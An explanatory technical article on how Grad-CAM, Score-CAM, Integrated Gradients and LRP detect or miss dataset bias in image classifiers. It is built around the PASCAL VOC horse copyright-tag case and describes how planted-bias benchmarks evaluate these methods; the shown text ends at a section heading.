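# How well Grad-CAM, Score-CAM, Integrated Gradients and LRP detect dataset bias, and how that is measured

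## Dataset bias, shortcuts and attribution maps

An image classifier assigns a label such as "horse" or "car" to a picture, after training on labelled pictures. Training favours any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that result only from how the pictures were collected, such as a watermark, a hospital's marker on an X-ray, or grass behind every cow. A classifier that has learned such a pattern can score well in testing and then fail in use. To catch the problem beforehand, researchers often compute attribution maps, which score each pixel or region of a picture for its part in one prediction and are usually viewed as heatmaps. Four common methods are Grad-CAM, Score-CAM, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Advocates and critics dispute how reliably these methods expose bias, and both cite the case of a classifier that identified horses by a copyright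 tag.

### A horse classifier and a copyright tag

The horse photographs come from PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 Flickr photographs with objects from twenty classes, which research groups used to compare their classifiers. In *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*, Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues describe how they tried to avoid systematic bias by having a program pick photographs at random from keyword search results, so that researchers' preferences would not affect the selection. They noticed one small bias, an excess of Christmas trees, because they downloaded the photographs in January and Flickr listed recent pictures first.

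They missed another regularity. About a fifth of the horse pictures have a photographer's copyright tag at the bottom or bottom left. That is between 50 and 60 tagged pictures in both the training set (287 horse pictures) and the test set (274).

In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) found the tag while comparing a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier. The latter is an older design that describes small patches of the picture by their edges, summarises those descriptions over the whole picture and over several fixed sub-areas, and draws a linear boundary for each class. The two were compared on average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures that contain the object above those that do not. On horses, the Fisher vector classifier scored 80.45% and the network 81.60%, too close to suggest that they worked differently.

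In the LRP heatmap for the network, the high pixel scores, which LRP calls relevance, were on the horse. For the Fisher vector classifier, nearly all of the relevance was in the bottom-left corner, where a close look at the photograph revealed the tag. An average of the heatmaps over many horse pictures also had high relevance in that corner, so the first picture was not an exception.

A heatmap that highlights the corner only suggests that the classifier relies on the tag, so the researchers tested this by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer labelled it "horse", while the network's output barely changed. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, added the converse test. They placed a sports car on a green meadow, and the classifier correctly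 did not label it "horse" until they pasted in the tag. Clever Hans was a horse of about 1900 that seemed to do arithmetic but took its answers from the questioner's reactions, as Samek and Müller (2019) recount in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. "Clever Hans" has since become a common name for a classifier that is right for the wrong reason.

The edits are strong evidence that the classifier relied on the tag in the pictures concerned, but the tag explains only part of its score. Suppose the tag appeared on exactly a fifth of the horse test pictures and nowhere else. Ranking the tagged pictures first and the rest at random would then give an average precision of roughly 33%, compared with about 6% for a fully random ranking and 80% for the classifier. Much of the classifier's score must therefore have come from other features. Some of it came from hurdles. Many of the other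 horse pictures show riding tournaments, and Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the obstacles also counted heavily towards "horse".

The comparison also does not show that neural networks are immune, because the two classifiers differed in their data as well as their design. The network had already learned from ImageNet, a far larger collection that also contains animals, before its final training on the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC. Other researchers have since found the tag in the heatmaps of neural networks. In *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020), a standard network called VGG16, trained on the 2007 pictures, gave the tag high relevance in a horse picture. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), a network that learned to treat horses as anomalies among ordinary ImageNet pictures also responded to the tag.

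### The terms

A *dataset bias* is an association between an image feature and the label that holds in the collected data but not where the classifier will be used. The feature is called the *spurious feature*. In the horse example, it is the copyright tag, which horse photos outside the collection usually lack.

Whether a regularity counts as a bias depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, separates correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling creates. Waterbirds appear against water more often than landbirds do, and careful sampling would not remove that link. It becomes a problem when someone wants the classifier to rely on the bird rather than the background. A photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures is a product of sampling, as is the horse tag. The same Fisher vector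 classifier also relied on a correlation that exists in the world. It identified boats largely by the water beneath them, and labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

*Reliance* is how much a trained classifier's predictions change when someone adds or removes the spurious feature. For a single picture, it can be measured as f(picture with the tag) − f(picture without the tag), where f is the classifier's output for "horse" and the two pictures are otherwise identical. Averaging this difference over many pictures gives the classifier's overall reliance. A *shortcut*, in the survey's sense, is a spurious correlation that the model uses.

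The *attribution map* is the array of scores described above, one per pixel or region. To judge it by more than visual inspection, an evaluator needs a *mask*, the set of pixels known to hold the feature of interest. For the tag, a small rectangle in the corner would do. Bach and colleagues used the boxes that the PASCAL VOC organisers had drawn around each object, and calculated the ratio of average relevance outside the box to average relevance inside it. The Fisher vector classifier generally had the higher ratio, especially for boats and aeroplanes. Boxes are crude masks, as they point out, since a box around a slim aeroplane at an angle contains mostly sky. Some spurious features, such as a colour cast, affect every pixel and so have no useful mask.

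### Why test accuracy does not reveal the problem

Developers normally train a classifier on part of their data and measure its accuracy on the rest. This can detect a classifier that has only memorised its training pictures, but it can't detect reliance on a bias that runs through the whole collection, because a random split puts the bias in both parts.

This happened with the horse pictures. Everingham and Winn (2007), in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2007 (VOC2007) Development Kit*, report that the data were split evenly between training and test sets, with each class about equally common in both. The tag also appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures in each set. A classifier that had learned to identify horses by the tag could therefore do the same in the test and be scored as correct. Bach and colleagues conclude that for the class "horse", "test error does not predict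 well model quality".

In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit such data: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three give the right answers on new pictures made in the same way, so the test score doesn't show which one the network learned. The network had learned position, and its performance fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes to other places.

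The same problem affects the choice between candidate classifiers. Developers usually pick the one that does best on a validation set, another held-back portion of the same data. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that validation and test sets often share the training set's spurious correlations, so the misleadingly high scores last until the classifier is used in a new environment.

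Testing a classifier on data from another source can reveal dataset bias but rarely identifies the cause. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from the hospitals it had trained on but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and pneumonia rates differ between hospitals. In the 2007 PASCAL VOC challenge, nine methods trained on that year's pictures all did worse on the 2006 test pictures, by 5.0% to 12.7%. Everingham and colleagues suggested that either the 2007 pictures had too little variety or the classifiers had fitted the pictures' "peculiarities", but the scores did not show which. Heatmaps are attractive in such cases because they suggest where in the image to look for the cause.

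### Bias in the data, reliance in the model, visibility in the map

Accounts of the horse case often conflate three questions that require different evidence: whether the data contain a bias, whether the model relies on it, and whether a person can see that reliance in a map.

One can establish a bias in the data without a classifier, by counting how often the feature and the label occur together and asking whether the link will hold in use. For the horses, the evidence is the tag on a fifth of the pictures. One can establish that a trained classifier relies on the feature by changing it in some pictures and checking how the output changes, which doesn't require a map. Visibility depends on both what the map contains and how a human viewer interprets it.

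The answers can differ for the same classifier. A bias in the data makes a shortcut possible, but a classifier may not use it. Viewers of the maps may also overlook a feature that the classifier relies on. Lapuschkin and colleagues went through heatmaps for all twenty classes by hand without noticing that their neural network identified aeroplanes partly by the padding they had added at the borders to make the pictures square. They noticed it only after a program grouped similar heatmaps together. A map may also mark a feature that the classifier hardly uses. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) found that several methods highlight a visible watermark regardless of what the classifier learned about it, and they challenge the usual reading of the horse case on this ground.

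An attribution map gives direct evidence only about visibility. It is computed from one trained classifier and one picture, without the rest of the dataset or data from where the classifier will be used, so it cannot establish that a dataset bias exists. It also estimates reliance, but the quality of that estimate is in doubt. In the horse case, the heatmap showed the researchers where to look, but alone it supported only a good guess. They established the bias by counting tags and the reliance by testing the classifier on edited pictures.

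### Misses and false alarms

An attribution map can fail to mark a spurious feature that the classifier relies on (a *miss*) or mark one that it does not rely on (a *false alarm*). After a miss, developers may deploy a biased classifier because they believe it is unbiased. A false alarm may lead them to discard a sound classifier or spend weeks removing a harmless watermark from the data.

Because both definitions refer to reliance, a heatmap that marks the copyright tag is a false alarm if the classifier's output stays the same without the tag, even though the bias in the data is real. Counting either error therefore requires measuring reliance by some means other than the map. It also requires a cut-off, since both reliance and heatmap brightness vary by degree.

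How much an attribution map can add depends on what the evaluator already knows. Sometimes the evaluator suspects a particular feature. For example, a radiologist may know that one hospital puts a token on its scans and want to check whether the classifier uses it. The evaluator can then draw a mask around the token and compute the share of the attribution scores that falls inside it. Often the evaluator can also edit the token out of the scans and measure directly how much the classifier relies on it. When that edit is easy, the direct measurement makes the map nearly redundant.

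The horse tag was a harder case because nobody had thought of it as a feature. Samek and Müller write that the challenge's organisers and participants did not notice it for many years, and that a heatmap can expose such a fault from a single test picture. This is the strongest argument for attribution maps, but it is also their most demanding use, because there is no mask to score against and no edit to try until a person has looked at a bright patch and worked out what is there. That is easy when the map highlights a small tag in a corner and nothing else around it, but a bright patch on a horse's flank could mean shape, colour or coat texture, and the map alone does not show which.

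### A few terms from neural networks

Most tests of the four methods use convolutional networks rather than Fisher vectors. A convolutional network passes a picture through a series of layers, each of which slides small learned filters across the previous layer's output. The grid of one filter's responses is a *feature map*. The final layers combine the feature maps into a *class score* for each possible label, and the network predicts the label with the highest score. The *gradient* of a class score with respect to a pixel or feature-map value is the rate at which the score changes when that value changes very slightly and everything else stays fixed.

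## How the four methods compute their maps

Grad-CAM and Score-CAM build their attribution maps from the feature maps of a late layer, so they mark regions of the image. Integrated Gradients and LRP attribute the classifier's output to individual input pixels. Some spurious features are hard or impossible for a given method to mark, whatever the classifier has learned, and the formulas show which ones.

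### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last convolutional layer because its feature maps respond to meaningful things such as object parts and still record where they are in the picture. In the computation below, y is the class score and Aₖ is the k-th feature map of that layer, a grid of Z cells.

1. Pass the picture through the network and keep the feature maps.
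2. Compute the gradient of y with respect to every cell, and average it over each feature map to get one weight per map: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).
3. Add up the feature maps with these weights and set negative results to zero: L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ). ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, x), which most convolutional networks also use between their layers.
4. Enlarge L to the size of the picture by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells.

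The map is coarse. In VGG16 the last feature maps have 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels of a 224 × 224 image. The horse tag would fill a few cells, and enlarging the map would blur them into one patch. In *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification* (2021), Schaaf, de Mitri and colleagues tested all four methods on planted biases and enlarged their masks by 50%, partly because the Grad-CAM and Score-CAM maps were fuzzy.

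Coarse maps can be enough when the spurious feature is large. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG16 to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. The model did well on other pictures from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on the test set. The maps highlighted faces and hair, but the researchers also needed the pattern of errors (female doctors labelled "nurse") and a count of the pictures to establish that the problem was gender. In the count, 78% of the doctor pictures were of men and 93% of the nurse pictures were of women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy rose to 90% on a more balanced test set.

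A less obvious weakness is that the averaging in step 2 can highlight cells that don't affect the class score. Suppose a feature map has two cells with values 1 and 5, and the gradient is 4 at the first cell and 0 at the second. The average gradient is 2, so this feature map adds 2 to the heatmap at the first cell and 10 at the second, even though the second cell's value has no effect on the score. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, describe this fault and propose multiplying each cell by its own gradient instead, which here gives 4 and 0.

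How much the averaging matters depends on the network. If the network itself averages each feature map and passes the averages straight to a linear output layer, the gradient is the same in every cell and averaging loses nothing. VGG16 has fully connected layers after the convolutions, and these can weight each position differently. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a VGG-like network that could not use the lower part of the picture, and most CAM methods still gave positive scores there. A watermark there could therefore look like a shortcut even though the network had no access to it.

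The ReLU in step 3 removes negative evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues apply it because regions with negative values probably belong to other classes, and they found that maps without it located objects less well. When used to detect bias, the map therefore does not highlight a feature that *lowers* the score for "horse". An evaluator can reverse the sign of the gradients and compute a second map to show the regions that count against the class. If the weighted sum is negative everywhere, the ReLU produces an all-zero map. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) got some all-zero Grad-CAM maps in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* and left those pictures out of their analysis.

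Grad-CAM is cheap: one forward pass and part of a backward pass per picture.

### Score-CAM

Wang, Wang and colleagues (*Score-CAM*, 2019) keep the weighted sum of feature maps but object to using gradients as the weights, because a gradient can be close to zero even for an important feature. In one of their examples, they compared three feature maps by keeping only the region of the image that each one highlighted. The map that responded to a head had the largest Grad-CAM weight, but its region raised the class score least.

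Score-CAM therefore measures each feature map's effect by running the network again:

1. Enlarge feature map Aₖ to the size of the picture and rescale its values to lie between 0 and 1: Hₖ = (Aₖ − min Aₖ) / (max Aₖ − min Aₖ).
2. Multiply the picture by Hₖ, pixel by pixel, so that only the region where the feature map is active stays visible.
3. Pass this masked picture through the network and subtract the class score of a baseline image: Sₖ = f(X ∘ Hₖ) − f(X_b), where ∘ stands for the pixel-by-pixel product.
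4. Turn the results into positive weights that add up to 1: αₖ = exp(Sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ).
5. Compute ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ), as in Grad-CAM, and enlarge it.

The exponential in step 4 (the softmax function) makes the weights very unequal. If two feature maps differ by 5 in Sₖ, their weights differ by a factor of about 148. Wang and colleagues found that this helped the maps distinguish between classes. On a picture of a dog and a cat, the map for "cat" covered both animals with the raw scores as weights, but only the cat with the softmax weights.

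The softmax also makes every weight positive, so a feature map that lowers the class score gets a small positive weight instead of a negative one, and negative evidence is lost even before the final ReLU. The baseline score f(X_b) cancels in the softmax because it is the same for every feature map. Score-CAM still depends on a comparison image, because step 2 fades the hidden pixels towards zero, which is black, or the average colour if the program centres the pixel values first. Masking therefore doesn't change the look of a spurious feature that is already that colour, such as a black border.

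Score-CAM's weights, by contrast, come from actual changes in the network's output, which brings them closer to the definition of reliance. But reliance compares the picture with and without the tag, while Score-CAM shows the network little except the region in question. That tests whether the region is enough for the prediction, not whether the network could make the prediction without it. Each feature map also still gets only one weight. If a feature map responds to both the horse and the tag, its weight may come from the horse, and Score-CAM will then highlight the tag as well.

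Wang and colleagues give an example of finding dataset bias, in which the network classified a picture labelled "bicycle" as "person". They compared the maps for the two classes and traced the error to the person in the picture, since most of the bicycle pictures in the training set also contain people.

Score-CAM's maps have the same resolution as Grad-CAM's but take much more computation, because the method needs one forward pass for every feature map. The last convolutional layer of VGG16 has 512 feature maps.

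### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, address the same weakness of gradients differently. Their example is a network with a single input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would give x no credit, even though reducing x to 0 would reduce the output to 0. A gradient map would likewise give the tag no credit if a classifier were already certain of "horse" after seeing half of it.

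The remedy is to collect gradients on the way to the picture as well as at the picture itself. The evaluator chooses a *baseline* x′, an image meant to contain no signal, usually a black one. A straight path leads from the baseline to the picture x, through a series of progressively brighter versions of it. The attribution of pixel value i is the average gradient along that path, multiplied by how far the pixel value has moved:

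IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the one-input example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is ½, and multiplying it by 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in output.

That result is an example of *completeness*, the general property that the attributions of all the pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′). By the chain rule, each small step along the path changes the output by the sum, over all pixels, of the pixel's gradient times the change in its value. Over the whole path, these output changes add up to F(x) − F(x′), and each pixel's terms add up to its attribution.

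A program replaces the integral with a sum over m equally spaced points on the path:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k from 1 to m

Because of completeness, the evaluator can check this approximation by comparing the sum of the attributions with the actual change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the two within 5%. Arras and colleagues required an error below 1%, tried up to 30,000 steps, and discarded images that still failed.

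Integrated Gradients needs a forward and a backward pass for each step, so it takes far more compute than Grad-CAM. But it gives every pixel its own signed score, so a thin watermark can appear thin in the map, and evidence against the class remains visible.

The main difficulty is the baseline. The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero wherever the picture matches the baseline, so with a black baseline a black feature gets no attribution, however much the classifier relies on it. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) make the same point in *SmoothGrad* about every method that multiplies by pixel values. If black is coded as 0, the map for a black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball. Similarly, a map computed with a black baseline could highlight a white copyright line but not a black one.

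The choice of baseline can change the results a lot. Arras and colleagues used computer-generated scenes of coloured objects on a grey surface, with a network that answered questions about one of the objects. With a black baseline, 0.27 of the attribution fell on the object in question. With a grey baseline, made from the average colour of the training pictures, the share was 0.71. Part of this gain arises because a grey baseline gives a grey background little attribution. That helps when the background is known to be irrelevant, as it was here, but it would hide a background that the classifier had learned to use.

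Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among pixels, so a pixel's share need not match how much the classifier relies on it. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the function min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Along the path between them, x₁ is always the smaller of the two, so it gets the whole attribution of 1 and x₂ gets 0. Yet setting x₂ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. If x₁ were the horse and x₂ the tag, Integrated Gradients would attribute nothing to the tag even though the classifier required both.

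Sundararajan and colleagues argued for Integrated Gradients from axioms instead of tests because they could not find a test that separated a bad attribution method from a badly behaved network. One axiom requires zero attribution for any input the function ignores. They also claimed that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its kind that treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and then proves uniqueness from four other sets of axioms. The min example satisfies the original axioms, so those axioms do not rule out misses.

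### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP redistributes the class score f(x) backward through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) defines LRP by a conservation rule, which says that the relevance in each layer should add up to f(x). Many ways of distributing the relevance satisfy this rule, so LRP is a family of methods.

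The pass begins at the output, where the unit for the chosen class has relevance f(x). Consider a unit j that already has relevance Rⱼ. During the prediction, each unit i in the layer below had a value xᵢ and sent j the contribution zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ, where wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection. The sum of these contributions, plus a constant bⱼ called the bias term, is zⱼ. The *epsilon rule* returns relevance in proportion to the contributions:

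Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) × Rⱼ

The relevance of each unit i is then the sum of the shares it receives from all the units above it, Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢ←ⱼ, and the procedure moves down a layer. The small positive number ε keeps the shares from becoming enormous when zⱼ is close to zero.

Suppose a unit has relevance 1 and two inputs, which contributed 3 and 1, with no bias term. With ε = 0, the inputs receive 3/4 = 0.75 and 1/4 = 0.25. With ε = 10, the denominator is 14, so they receive about 0.21 and 0.07. The stabiliser ε absorbs the remaining 0.71, so the map no longer adds up to the class score.

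The fraction of relevance a unit loses depends on zⱼ, so the map's pattern changes as well as its overall brightness. A neighbouring unit with relevance 1 and total contributions of 40 would pass on 40/50, or 0.8, compared with 0.29 for the unit above. A large ε therefore shifts the map towards strongly activated units, and the effect builds up over the layers. Schaaf and colleagues used ε = 10, and Arras and colleagues used 0.001. How much a value of 10 distorts a map depends on the typical size of zⱼ in the network.

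Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that, when ε is very small and the network's only non-linear functions are ReLUs, the epsilon rule gives the same result as multiplying each pixel value by its gradient. LRP with this rule therefore has an implicit baseline of zero, and pixels with the value 0 get no relevance. It also shares the gradient's problem with flat regions. In Sundararajan and colleagues' example at x = 2, x receives no relevance because the bias term absorbs it all.

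Sundararajan and colleagues also object that LRP can produce different maps for two networks that give identical outputs for every possible input. This would be a problem for an evaluator, because a network's reliance on a feature depends only on its outputs. The objection doesn't apply to the epsilon rule as written here in ReLU networks when ε is negligible, because the maps then depend on gradients, which are the same for networks that compute the same function. It can still apply to other versions of LRP.

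The *alpha-beta rule* separates the contributions that raised zⱼ from those that lowered it:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ × (α · zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ + β · zᵢⱼ⁻/zⱼ⁻), with α + β = 1

Here zⱼ⁺ is the sum of the positive contributions and zⱼ⁻ the sum of the negative ones, each with its part of the bias term. If the earlier case has a third input with a contribution of −1, the epsilon rule with ε = 0 gives the three inputs relevances of 1, 0.33 and −0.33. The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = −1 gives 1.5, 0.5 and −1, which emphasizes the conflict between positive and negative contributions more. With α = 1 and β = 0 it gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

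The last setting is common and removes negative evidence, so a positive class score can only produce positive relevance. In the tests by Arras and colleagues, the best version of LRP used this setting in all hidden layers and a special rule for the pixels, while the version with the epsilon rule in every layer did very badly. Many researchers combine the epsilon and alpha-beta rules. *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* (Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, 2021), for example, used the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in most of the convolutional ones. A result for LRP with one set of rules may therefore not hold with others.

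LRP computes a pixel-level map with one forward and one backward pass. The maps have lower resolution for classifiers such as the Fisher vector model that relied on the horse tag, because LRP first assigns relevance to small image patches and then spreads each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels.

### Other methods in the comparisons

Later experiments include five more methods. The *gradient* map, introduced as the saliency map in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), scores each pixel by the gradient of the class score with respect to it, usually as an absolute value. *SmoothGrad*, by Smilkov and colleagues, averages the gradient maps of many copies of the picture with different random noise added. *Guided Backpropagation*, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), computes a gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU on the way back. *LIME*, from *Why Should I Trust You?*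 (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input. For pictures, this usually means hiding different patches and recording the outputs. *SHAP*, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), bases each feature's importance on its average effect on the output over all the orders in which features could be added.

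### From raw scores to a finished map

Evaluators rarely score or look at the raw output of these formulas. A colour picture has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so Integrated Gradients and LRP return three scores per pixel, while Grad-CAM and Score-CAM return one. To compare an Integrated Gradients or LRP map with a mask, the evaluator has to combine the three scores, and researchers do not agree on how.

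Suppose a pixel's three scores, one per colour channel, are 2, −2 and 0. Adding them gives 0, so the pixel looks irrelevant, but adding their squares gives 8, so it looks important. Sundararajan and colleagues add up the scores, while Schaaf and colleagues add up the squares. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining the scores and found that the best one depended on the metric. Summing the squares did best on the share of attribution inside the mask, and taking the largest absolute value did best on the position of the highest-scoring pixels.

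Squaring also makes a map look more concentrated. In a ten-pixel picture where the tag is one pixel with a score of 3 and the other nine pixels score 1 each, the tag holds 3/12 of the total, or 25%. After squaring, it holds 9/18, or 50%, although the classifier and the method are the same. Grad-CAM and Score-CAM maps have a single channel and don't need squaring, so a comparison that squares only the other maps favours any of those that already peak inside the mask.

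Taking absolute values or squares of the scores turns evidence against a class into evidence for it. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute gradients gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, perhaps because the sign of a gradient often depends on whether an object is lighter or darker than its background. Ancona and colleagues avoid absolute values because they hide the difference between positive and negative evidence. This difference can be important for a spurious feature. For example, a hospital's token may push a classifier towards "pneumonia" or away from it, and an unsigned map looks the same in both cases. Arias-Duart and colleagues set negative scores to zero, which keeps the meaning of the positive scores but hides a token that pushes the classifier away from "pneumonia".

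The choices in three studies that later comparisons draw on show how far practice varies.

| Study | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Combining and signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaaf and colleagues | black baseline, 64 steps | epsilon rule, ε = 10 | sum of squares over the colour channels |
| Arras and colleagues | best of three baselines, 300 to 30,000 steps | best of several combinations of rules | best of ten ways of combining |
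| Arias-Duart and colleagues | black baseline, 30 steps | epsilon rule in fully connected layers, mostly α = 1, β = 0 in convolutional ones | negative scores set to zero |

Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings by its score on the benchmark itself, so they report how well each method does at its best. Someone looking for an unknown bias can't be sure of matching that performance.

Before displaying a map, programs usually also *normalise* it, often by dividing every score by the largest absolute score in the picture. In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, for example, the LRP maps run from −1, in blue, to 1, in red. Dividing by a constant does not change the share of attribution inside a mask, but it makes the strongest patch in each picture appear at full brightness, even if its raw score is tiny. Bach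 and colleagues warn that this can make noise look like evidence if the class is absent from the picture. They suggest dividing by the maximum over a whole set of pictures when the relative strength of the scores matters. It matters when an evaluator compares a biased model with a reference model by eye, because separate normalisation can make a faint response to a watermark look as strong as a decisive one.

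Some programs also cap the highest scores. Smilkov and colleagues found that a few extreme pixels could leave the rest of a map almost black, and they recommend capping values at the 99th percentile. This makes the map easier to read, but a small tag may cover less than 1% of the picture, and if its pixels have the highest scores, the cap lowers them.

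## Training a classifier whose bias is known

To judge whether an attribution map is right, an evaluator has to know what the classifier relies on, and nobody knows this for a classifier trained on ordinary photographs. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) note in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that this rules out a direct test on natural data, because nobody has identified the spurious features that the maps should reveal. The horse tag became a known bias because a map revealed it, so it can't show how often maps miss a bias.

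Some evaluators assume instead that an accurate classifier relies on the object it should recognise, so they score a map by how well it marks that object. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, argue that such a score mixes up errors in the map with errors in the classifier. A classifier might recognise a baseball bat by the batter and glove that usually appear with it. A map that correctly marks the batter and glove would then score worse than one that wrongly marks the bat. The score is therefore unreliable when the classifier has learned a shortcut, which is when an evaluator most needs it.

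To create a known bias, researchers add a feature to ordinary images so that it correlates with one class. They then train a classifier on these images and check whether the attribution maps highlight the feature.

### The procedure

1. Choose a feature and record its mask in each picture.
2. Add the feature to pictures of one class at a chosen rate, and to the other classes at a lower rate or not at all.
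3. Train a biased model on these pictures and a reference model of the same design on pictures without the link.
4. Confirm that the biased model relies on the feature and the reference model does not.
5. Compute maps for both models on the same pictures and score them against the mask.

Step 4 has to come before step 5 because, if the model never learned to use a feature, a map that leaves it out is correct and shouldn't be counted as a miss.

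In their cat-and-dog experiment, Clark and colleagues took 4,800 pictures of each animal and put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. They trained two kinds of reference model, one on pictures where half of each class had the watermark and one on pictures without watermarks. They compared the models by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen dog picture gets a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat picture (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

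| Trained on | Tested on 80/20 watermarks | Tested on 50/50 watermarks | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 watermarks (biased) | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 50/50 watermarks (reference) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| no watermarks (reference) | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The biased model's score drops by 0.13 when the watermark stops predicting the animal, while the 50/50 reference model's score doesn't drop. This is good evidence that the biased model relies on the watermark. It also uses other features, because on both test sets it scores much higher than a rule that called every watermarked picture a dog, which would score 0.80 on the 80/20 pictures and 0.50 on the 50/50 ones.

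The last row shows that watermarks somewhat disturb even the model trained without them, which had no chance to link them to either animal. If its maps differ from those of the biased model, the cause could be that watermarks are new to it, rather than that it hasn't linked them to an animal. Using the 50/50 model as the reference avoids this problem because that model saw as many watermarks in training as the biased model did.

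Schaaf and colleagues, whose biased training pictures paired cats with a ball and apples with an apple tree in the background, also used accuracy to check how much their networks relied on these pairings. The biased networks lost 17 to 25 percentage points on pictures without the pairings, while the reference networks, trained without them, lost at most 8 points on pictures that had them. A network that recognised cats only by the ball would have labelled every cat "dog" once the balls were gone, and scored about 50% on an even mix of cats and dogs. The two biased cat-and-dog networks still scored 74% and 80%, so they relied only partly on the ball.

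### What to plant

The planted feature determines which weaknesses of the maps a test can expose. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted a hospital tag, a pair of stripes and a background blur in X-rays of hands and knees and in pictures of dogs. Zhou and colleagues used five features that could enter a collection by accident: blur towards the edges, a dimmed centre, a band of shifted colours, a band of random pixels, and a watermark of "IMG" and four random digits.

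| Feature | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Small object | ball in cat pictures (Schaaf and colleagues) | whether a map can separate one object from another when its position varies |
| Tag | "MGH" on hand X-rays (Adebayo and colleagues, 2022) | the easiest case, a small and sharp mark like the one on the horse pictures |
| Stripe | band of shifted colours (Zhou and colleagues) | a feature that can run across the subject |
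| Translucent watermark | overlay on cats and dogs (Clark and colleagues) | a feature that shares its pixels with the subject or background |
| Background | apple tree behind apples (Schaaf and colleagues) | a large, diffuse feature with no single spot to mark |
| Blur | blurred background (Adebayo and colleagues, 2022) | a feature with a location but no object for a viewer to recognise |
| Brightness | whole picture lighter or darker (Clark and colleagues) | a feature that changes every pixel, so no mask can isolate it |

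A brightness bias can be very strong even though it has no useful mask. Clark and colleagues darkened half of their animal pictures and lightened half of their vehicle pictures. The model trained on them scored an AUROC of 0.97 on pictures altered the same way, but only 0.64 when lightness no longer depended on the class, a larger drop than the watermark caused. Tests that use only tags and small objects leave out such biases and may make attribution maps look more useful than they are.

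How often a bias appears with its class also matters. The horse tag appeared on only some of the horse pictures, whereas many planted biases appear in every picture of their class. This makes the classifier more likely to rely strongly on the bias, but does not guarantee that it will.

### Why a perfect correlation does not prove reliance

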